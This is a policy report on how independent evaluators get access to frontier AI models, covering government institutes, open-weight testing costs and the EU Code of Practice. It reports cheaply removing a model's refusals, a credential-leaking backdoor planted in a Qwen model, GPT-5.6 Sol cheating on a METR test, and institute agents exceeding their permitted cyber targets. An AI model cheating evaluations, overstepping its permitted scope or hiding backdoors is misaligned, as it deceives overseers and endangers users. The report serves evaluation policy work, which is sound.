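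Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had it. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice declined, within a month, to submit a model for testing.

The damage was limited. De Zoete said the institute still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the UK would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models and that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

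The reversal had nothing to do with more money for the institute. The institute was already the best-funded government body of its kind when the White House made its request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Narayan had lobbied the Americans, and he credited a gathering of ministers and AI executives hosted by King Charles with helping to secure the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

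Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no power to compel companies and relies on their goodwill. A British law giving it the right to test models could have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse of its own accord. But if Washington formally banned the export, Anthropic would have to break either American or British law, and it would probably obey the US, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff.

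A formal ban is a real risk. In June 2026, temporary American export controls made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. The British institute had already tested both. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to them before release.

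Canada is a clearer case of a country with funds but without access. It launched an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, not far below the US center's $10 million. Yet if no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, neither the Canadian institute nor those in France, Japan and other countries had it. The US center can build on good relations with American developers, and the US government can ask them to show it their models first.

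### Europe's five-month wait

The UK institute had already tested Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. On 15 April, about a week later, the British government warned business leaders that the institute had found Mythos substantially stronger at cyber offence than earlier models (*Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, 2026).

The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos without success. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing its cyber model ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

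At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join the Mythos preview programme, Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. Officials and the company negotiated terms for keeping the model secure. The American restriction on foreign users followed. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

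ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement. It had received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos the agency is testing. If the cyber safeguards are on, ENISA will mostly learn what they block. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has received any version of Mythos.

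The Commission's legal powers may have persuaded Anthropic to share Mythos, but the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. Its powers over the most capable general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and it had said in advance that it would use them to get Mythos if necessary. It got access about five weeks later. However, Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before the powers took effect, and the American restriction accounts for at least some of the delay. OpenAI shared its models without being ordered to.

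The Commission's powers also have a gap, because the AI Act covers only models that a developer places on the EU market. If a developer offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission may have no legal basis for asking to see it. So a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell in Europe could be the hardest for Europeans to test, at least until someone steals it or another company builds an equally capable one.

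In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work to help the AI Office with AI safety, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, among other subjects. It wanted contractors to supply descriptions of how harm might happen, tests based on them, and software for testing agents. SecureBio takes part in one of the resulting contracts. Contracting is a sensible way for an office that began enforcement with 36 people to get specialists quickly, and it gives evaluators income that does not come from developers.

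But the contracts can't supply unreleased models, which the AI Office would have to obtain by agreement or by order. The contracts will probably be more useful if the Commission starts to use its powers, because it would then have tests ready and people able to interpret the results.

### Nuclear weapons knowledge

Biology evaluators mostly decide for themselves which questions are too dangerous to publish, whereas American law governs what can be published about nuclear weapons. Officials normally classify a document because they judge that its release would damage national security. But under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing the nuclear material for them, is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because,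 on the government's reading, it is restricted even if a private person works it out alone.

Congress wanted to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, and the reasoning still holds. A weapon design stays useful for decades, whereas a software flaw eventually gets fixed. Once a design leaks, the government can't take the information back, and any state or group that later gets enough uranium or plutonium could use it. So the law limits access to people who have passed a background investigation and need the information for their work. However much money an evaluator has, it can't apply for a clearance on its own and needs a government agency, or a contractor that already works for one, to sponsor it.

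This makes it nearly impossible to test weapons knowledge independently. An uncleared tester who asks a model how to design a warhead can't tell whether the answer is right. If the tester works out a correct answer to mark the model's, the marking guide may be Restricted Data. A careful group could ask only about published physics, but a high score would be little evidence of whether the model can fill in the secret parts.

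The courts have never settled how far the law binds private citizens. In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A small nonprofit would be unwise to risk a similar lawsuit over a set of exam questions.

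Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, got round the problem by combining the agency's knowledge and security clearances with Anthropic's model. From April 2024, the agency's specialists tested Claude models in a classified environment, where they could compare the answers with what they knew to be true.

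The NNSA then used secret knowledge to write a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or history. The list's level of secrecy let the agency share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier. The agency checked the classifier against artificial conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

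Outsiders can't check this figure, because they can't see the list or judge the hardest cases. They have to trust a company and an agency that both want the classifier to succeed. But the arrangement shows that a body with secret knowledge can help people without clearances by giving them something less sensitive derived from it. A biology institute could do the same for a small evaluator, for example by reviewing its questions and telling it which ones cover the steps that matter to a real attacker.

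### Could an institute lend its access?

So far, the institutes have mostly shared tools and money. The UK institute's Inspect software is free, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the institute's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 a project. That would pay for at least 25 projects, each about the size of smaller philanthropic grants. Neither the fund's grants nor the philanthropic ones include access to a model.

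Governments share access mainly with each other. After the o1 test, the US center worked with its British counterpart on its 2025 security work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, according to NIST. The TRAINS Taskforce brings in other US agencies. The closest attempt to include a private tester was the US institute's voluntary arrangement with Scale AI, which was already a large company. SecureBio's contract with the US center may give it a closer view of the center's work, though neither has said whether the contract covers unreleased models.

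An institute can't pass a model on to others, because its agreements are with the developer, who can end them, but it could run other people's tests. A small group would write a test in Inspect, try it on public models, and give it to the institute. The institute would run it on the unreleased model during its own testing window and return the scores, or publish them after the model's release. Nobody new would have access to the model, so the developer would have less reason to worry about leaks. A test that runs automatically would fit into the institute's first tier and take little staff time.

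Under this arrangement, the people who wrote the test couldn't read the transcripts, which is how METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, or adjust their prompts when the model misunderstood a task. A low score might reflect a badly set-up test. The institute's staff would have to check for these problems in a window that is already too short, and the developer would probably insist on approving what the test writers learned. The arrangement would still be a useful first step for newcomers, who could show that their test works on a frontier model before asking a developer for their own access.

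Lending facilities would be easier, since tests on public models need no developer's permission. An institute could let a visiting team use its secure rooms and isolated networks for these tests, and could sponsor clearances for a few outside specialists through a contract. The UK institute might hesitate, since its agents went beyond their permitted targets during the July cyber tests. Like private evaluators, it also relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, and a visitor's mistake could damage their goodwill.

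### What public money bought

The UK institute's large budget has let it hire more than 100 technical staff, even though it pays less than the private sector, and their findings gave OpenAI a reason to keep working with the institute. On 24 October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly twice the institute's yearly budget, though the government may spread it over several years. The pledge came twelve days after Narayan announced that access was secure, so the money can pay for more thorough tests of the models Britain already receives.

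The same package includes £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for the lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is up to twice the state's contribution. The lab is separate from the institute and won't necessarily test models, but a government that depends on the two companies for a biosecurity lab may find it harder to publish an unwelcome report about their products.

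The US center, by contrast, has the strongest claim to access American developers' models but very little money. In 2026, one director lost the job within days of being hired, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Officials there now report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead the administration to soften or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more funding.

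OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and in June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put it into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A bigger budget would pay for more testers but do less about the missing reports, since the public and other evaluators can't use findings that stay inside the government. The law would help more if it also required the center to publish.

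Funding is the easier part of the problem for the EU. The Commission could hire more people and sign more contracts within its existing powers, but it has not yet shown that it can make a developer hand over a model that the US government wants to keep in the country. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with the frontier developers. That advice would also suit the AI Office, which can start testing models that are already public without waiting for an agreement.

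## Open-weight models: testing without a developer's permission

In July 2026 Anthropic could stop outside cyber tests of its unreleased models because it controlled access to them. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can download its parameters (the weights), run it and change it. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US Military Academy, the developer can't recall the weights. Evaluators don't need permission to test such a model, so if they still struggle, the cause must be something other than access.

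### What the weights allow

Someone with a model's weights can do nearly everything allowed by the deepest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, including reading the model's activations and training it further. But they don't get the developer's knowledge of the model. Security researchers at F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), found that developers of Chinese open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data. An evaluator who downloads one of these models also gets no assurances like those OpenAI gave METR about the training of GPT-5.

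Evaluators of an open model can make their own helpful-only version. *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI. One expert spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours on further training, which cut the model's refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 100% to 5%. The altered model gave detailed instructions for building bombs and making chemical weapons, and it seems to have kept nearly all its abilities.

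Removing refusals is much easier than teaching a model new skills. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to teach it skills that would make it as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the model on biology tasks related to creating threats and on capture-the-flag exercises. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its High level for biological risk. Outsiders only reviewed this work, but now that the weights are public, a grant could pay for an independent attempt to repeat it.

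A tester of an open model also has no deadline, and another group can repeat the test on the same weights years later. During Active Site's laboratory trial in 2025, participants got new models partway through as companies released them. A trial on an open model could keep one version throughout.

Exact replication depends on having the right file, though. In joint guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia warn that a model may have been modified or repackaged before it reaches the user. They advise checking a cryptographic signature before testing how the model behaves. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the risk by using a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When triggered, the backdoor made the model reveal a software project's credentials.

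Government testers have used little of the freedom that open weights give them. The US center (CAISI) left the refusal training in place when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that the institute made no special effort to draw out the full ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro when it tested them in July 2026. This probably mattered little for the cyber tests, because DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task and the institute got round that by asking again. It could matter more in biology, where GLM-5.2 declined some sensitive questions.

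### What it costs to run a trillion parameters

The strongest open models are too large for an ordinary computer. The memory they need depends on the number of parameters $P$ and on how many bits $b$ the machine uses to store each one. Allowing an extra 20% for the text the model is working on, the number of chips with memory $m$ is

$$\text{chips} = \frac{P \times b/8 \times 1.2}{m},$$

rounded up. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and cloud companies usually rent such chips in machines of eight. The table assumes a rent of $4 an hour for each chip. Prices vary a good deal, and Hugging Face's estimate for the MLE-Bench test implies about $1.50 an hour for a much smaller chip. The size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, about 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1,560 GB download, comes from Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*

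| Model | Weights | With 20% extra | H200 chips needed | Chips rented | Cost per hour | Cost for 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 600 GB | 5 | 8 | $32 | $23,040 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 9 | 16 | $64 | $46,080 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 18 | 24 | $96 | $69,120 |
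| Kimi K3, as downloaded | 1,560 GB | 1,872 GB | 14 | 16 | $64 | $46,080 |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves money but may make the model slightly worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai appears to serve it to customers that way, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its setup was sound. Without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores on those tests were 5–10% lower.

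Many testers don't need to rent machines, because any company with servers can sell access to an open model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. According to the UK's AISI, one run of up to 100 million tokens on its simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its real costs may differ. Renting two machines costs $10,752 a week in the table above, enough for 233 of the GLM-5.2 runs.

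Renting whole machines makes sense mainly for testers who want to study the model's internals or keep their questions off other people's servers. It also avoids a source of error. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that outside hosts may serve a degraded version, which would make open models look weaker than they are. Hosting is a moderate expense for any group with a grant, since a month on two machines takes 23% of $200,000, the smallest grant in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

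### What a download does not solve

A trial in which novices grow cells needs the same laboratory, safety officers and ethics approval whichever model advises them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that scores on written tasks may not predict what people achieve in the laboratory, and the 2025 trial supported this. Good written tests are also hard to get. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models refuse biological requests, says that most policies treat material as either public or private and give little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers.

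The US center's private biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, without checking whether the answers were correct. From this test, the public knows that GLM-5.2 answers such questions more readily than American models do, but not whether the answers would help anyone.

Open-weight models are no easier to contain, because no developer monitors a downloaded copy and the evaluator has to do all the monitoring. An evaluator who removes the refusals must also guard the altered copy. Stealing that copy would do less damage than stealing an unreleased closed model, since a thief with $500 and some skill could make a similar copy without stealing it.

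Developers of open models still decide when to release the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot did release the weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

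### Who has published tests

If needing permission were the main barrier to newcomers, they should be more visible among the testers of open models, and to some extent they are.

Besides GLM-5.2, the US center tested DeepSeek V3.1 and then, in late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, according to NIST. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed its own model, Inkling. People from eight universities and two research programmes tested Kimi K2.5.

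The newer evaluators are varied. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, to build working attacks on six releases. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, covers a Vals AI test on simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model. Each attack cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the safety start-up Gray Swan, has published reports on 78 models, some of them open. Agarwal (2026) published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, a one-author audit, two weeks after the model's weights were due.

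| Group | Published evaluations of open-weight models, 2025–26 | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established private evaluators | METR on DeepSeek models | 1 |
| Governments | US center on DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2; UK institute on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro; both on Kimi K3 | 5 |
| Developers | OpenAI on gpt-oss; Thinking Machines on Inkling | 2 |
| Universities and fellowships | Joint team on Kimi K2.5 | 1 |
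| Newcomers to this kind of test | Epoch AI on GLM-5.3; Vals AI on DeepSeek; Gray Swan on many models; Agarwal on Kimi K3 | 4 |

Five of the 13 come from universities or newcomers. By contrast, the four outside assessors in OpenAI's 2025 account of its testing were all established evaluators. This difference fits the view that the need for permission keeps capable groups out of pre-release testing.

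The newcomers' work is narrower than the count implies. Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold, so they are weak evidence of what a model could do without them. Epoch AI and Vals AI tested cyber ability directly, but neither ran a biology test. At least nine of the 13 evaluations cover cyber ability, while the clearest tests of biological ability are OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and the Kimi K2.5 study. Hazardous information may explain the difference, since anyone can download the main cyber benchmarks but the best virology questions are restricted. Cyber ability may also have drawn more testers in 2026 because it improved so fast.

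The list is also incomplete. Apollo, SecureBio or groups that write in Chinese may have published results on open models that belong in it, and companies rarely publish tests they run for their own use. The number in the first row is probably too low. The count also gives a one-person audit the same weight as a government report. The list is good evidence that outsiders can test open models, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

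### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on its index of many benchmarks. It then counted the days since the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated samples of the data.

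If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That was above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025), so on the stricter rule it was at least five months behind.

Other measurements give similar figures.

| Measurement | What it compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
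| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average; 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | About 6 and 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

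The UK institute's results put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further on the simulated attack, performing worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time.

The true gap may be larger than most of these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed developers sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

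### What open models can teach about closed ones

Working on open models is a good way for a new organisation to learn. The organisation can write tasks, practise drawing out a model's abilities and build a secure test environment around a strong model without asking anybody's permission. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, or about $6,000 for all six releases. A small group could afford that, and Mozilla could use the result to ship its fixes sooner.

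Some companies may pay for independent tests of open models, because those that run the models themselves have to supply safety controls that a closed model's developer would otherwise provide. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Outside tests are also more necessary for open models because the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover them (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

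Closed models usually show a new ability first, and AISI treats the months before an open model catches up as time for defenders to prepare. Testing the open model shows whether that time has run out. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed AISI's whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, but anyone can now download a model that can sometimes complete it. Such a finding can't undo the release, so it is most useful to defenders and to whoever decides about the next model.

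Testing open-weight models is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a new closed model. When the two institutes assessed Kimi K3, it reached step 17 of the 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 gained full control of its target in none of the 41 exploit tasks, compared with an average of 20 for those models. Adding a few months' progress to K3's results would not have produced the American ones, because the closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. A closed model's safety classifiers and its tendency to notice that it is in a test are also specific to that model, so someone has to run it to measure them.

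A slow test adds to the delay. Active Site's trial took about eight months from its first session to publication. If the same trial used an open model that was four months behind the frontier at the start, the published results would describe abilities about a year old.

A newcomer can demonstrate its skill to a developer by publishing work on open models, but this does not show that it can keep information confidential, which is a large part of what pre-release contracts require.

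## Attempts to open access: the EU code, state audit laws and secure enclaves

An organisation that has tested open-weight models well still needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release. European regulators and some American states have tried to make developers accept more outside scrutiny, and engineers have worked on ways for developers to give access to testers they do not yet trust.

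### When the EU code calls for outsiders

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to comply some other way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

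The EU code's chapter on safety and security, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to assess at least four risks before putting a new model on the EU market: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Both the company's own staff and qualified independent outsiders must test the model for each risk.

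A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must not know of any difference between the two that would materially raise the risk. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model that beats the reference model at hacking but not at biology would need an outside cyber test but no outside biology test. The company decides for itself whether its model qualifies and justifies the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office.

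A signatory can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is easiest to use when there are few evaluators, so a grant that creates another qualified evaluator makes it harder for a developer to use.

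But the developer can still choose someone else, and the timetable favours organisations it already knows. A search of 20 business days followed by 20 more days of testing takes eight weeks. A company in a hurry can save four weeks by using an evaluator already under contract.

### Who counts as qualified

Under the Code, outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. Suggested evidence of expertise includes a doctorate, a published and widely used evaluation method, three years of relevant work, or equivalent experience.

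None of these conditions requires past access to an unreleased model. A virologist and two engineers who had published good tests of open-weight models could meet the expertise conditions, and a grant could pay for the security. The vaguest condition is that evaluators have "appropriate" security protocols. If a developer took "appropriate" to mean 24-hour monitoring and a dedicated security team, only established evaluators would qualify.

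Evaluators must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Code does not ban payment, so the question is how much income from one company amounts to dependence. Independent grants make this condition easier to meet, as they do for Anthropic's similar rule for embedded evaluators. The AI Office held a workshop on qualifications and independence and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

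### What the evaluator should get

The table compares the resources that signatories promise to give outside evaluators with cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Resource | What a signatory should provide | What outside testers have had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | A version with the fewest safeguards and, as appropriate, raw reasoning, activations and gradients | Helpful-only versions for some; Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator that had used a closed model's internals |
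| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate | Written assurances to METR about GPT-5's training |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; 20 business days suits most | 15 business days for METR with GPT-5; four for SecureBio with Astra |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | A single rate-limited connection that several testers shared |
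| People | Adequate staffing, and engineers to fix bugs and unwanted refusals | Varies; the developer may accept an outside evaluator's word that its staffing is adequate |

In principle, these terms address most of the shortages that money alone cannot fix. But the developer's duty to protect the model's parameters from insiders takes priority, so it can still refuse some kinds of access on security grounds.

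Much depends on how people interpret the words "adequate" and "appropriate". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but does not define "adequate". A developer might think a week is adequate for an automated set of questions that the evaluator has already used on ten models. The evaluator might say it needs four weeks because its old prompts can't get past the new model's refusals. Industry lobbyists had objected to an earlier draft that called for "non-restrictive" access, arguing that it went far beyond what developers were then offering.

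Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that no common framework describes what kinds of access evaluators should have. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed could fill this gap if the AI Office adopted them, for example by stating which level each kind of test needs.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise, as with OpenAI's Astra. SecureBio had four business days to test it, a fifth of the 20 days the Code gives as an example. But the 20 days are not a minimum, and OpenAI may have relied on another evaluator for its biology testing under the Code. The company has to describe the access it gave in its report to the AI Office, but the public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

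The pre-release rules also leave existing contracts in place. Signatories need only pass on outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality obligations allow, so an evaluator that signed away the right to publish doesn't get it back. Developers make their promises to the Commission, so an evaluator they turn down has no claim to the model.

### Access and legal protection after release

Rules for models already on the market are more generous to newcomers. Signatories promise "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through a programming interface, on their premises or on hardware they supply. They also promise to publish their criteria for judging applications, so a new group could read them before applying. The exemption for similarly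 safe models also applies.

This could help a group with a $200,000 grant more than the savings on tokens, because the group can't use the grant to buy a version of the model without the usual refusals. Each company still sets its own criteria for access and can make them much stricter for this helpful-only version.

Testers who try to break a model's safeguards also risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit, because they usually have to violate the terms of service. The Code's signatories promise no legal or technical retaliation against the evaluators as long as they:

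- do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data illegally, and delete any that they come across;
- do not knowingly do anything with the access that could seriously endanger the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone; and
- follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

The company can delay publication for at most 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. OpenAI's 2025 contracts for pre-release testing required written approval for publication, with no such limit. The company also promises not to train its models on the tests without permission, which would help evaluators whose test questions are restricted.

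The protection seems to cover only evaluators a company admits under these rules. A graduate student who jailbreaks a public model without applying would have to rely on the company's goodwill. A funder could pay for a lawyer, but only the company or the law can rule out a lawsuit in advance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Many of the questions were not about testing. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set concerned safety, including outside evaluations, and another went to more than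 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had replied to the questions on safety and that the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She called the use of outside experts an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. The Act is less clear, because its binding articles require evaluation and adversarial testing but only its preamble mentions independent external testing. The distinction matters most for a company like Meta, which has not signed the Code.

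In early November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, some of which it had learned about from the press. A spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3% of their annual global turnover, but it describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

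By late November the Commission had announced no fine and no evaluation of its own under these powers. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell then urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests. They argued that the strictest obligations depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator, and requesting information is the normal first step.

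Outside evaluators may have more to gain from a power the Commission has not yet used, which lets it demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission selects these experts and the technical means by which developers must give them access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The version of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers access through programming interfaces or other suitable means, including source code.

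An evaluator appointed this way would not need to be on good terms with the developer. Whether the power lets in new organisations depends on whom the Commission appoints. It could choose a small university team with the right expertise, but for its first contested case it will probably want people whose competence the developer can't easily attack in court.

### Audit laws in American states

US states have paid more attention to audits than to access. An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard or does what it claims, which may not involve running the model.

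Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. This creates a steady market for audits and prevents developers from refusing access to every auditor. But it gives no particular evaluator a right to access the model, because the developer hires the auditor. A yearly audit would also come after many of the releases it covers, since a developer can release several major models in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026.

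The 2025 version of California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could use the certificate as a defence if sued over injury or property damage. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that wanted the legal protection would have a reason to give the certifier whatever it asked for. Most evaluators have less to offer in return for access. However, a certifier would need a detailed plan that satisfied the attorney general, which an established organisation could write much more easily than a new one. Competing certifiers might also attract customers by being lenient, so the attorney general would have to supervise them closely.

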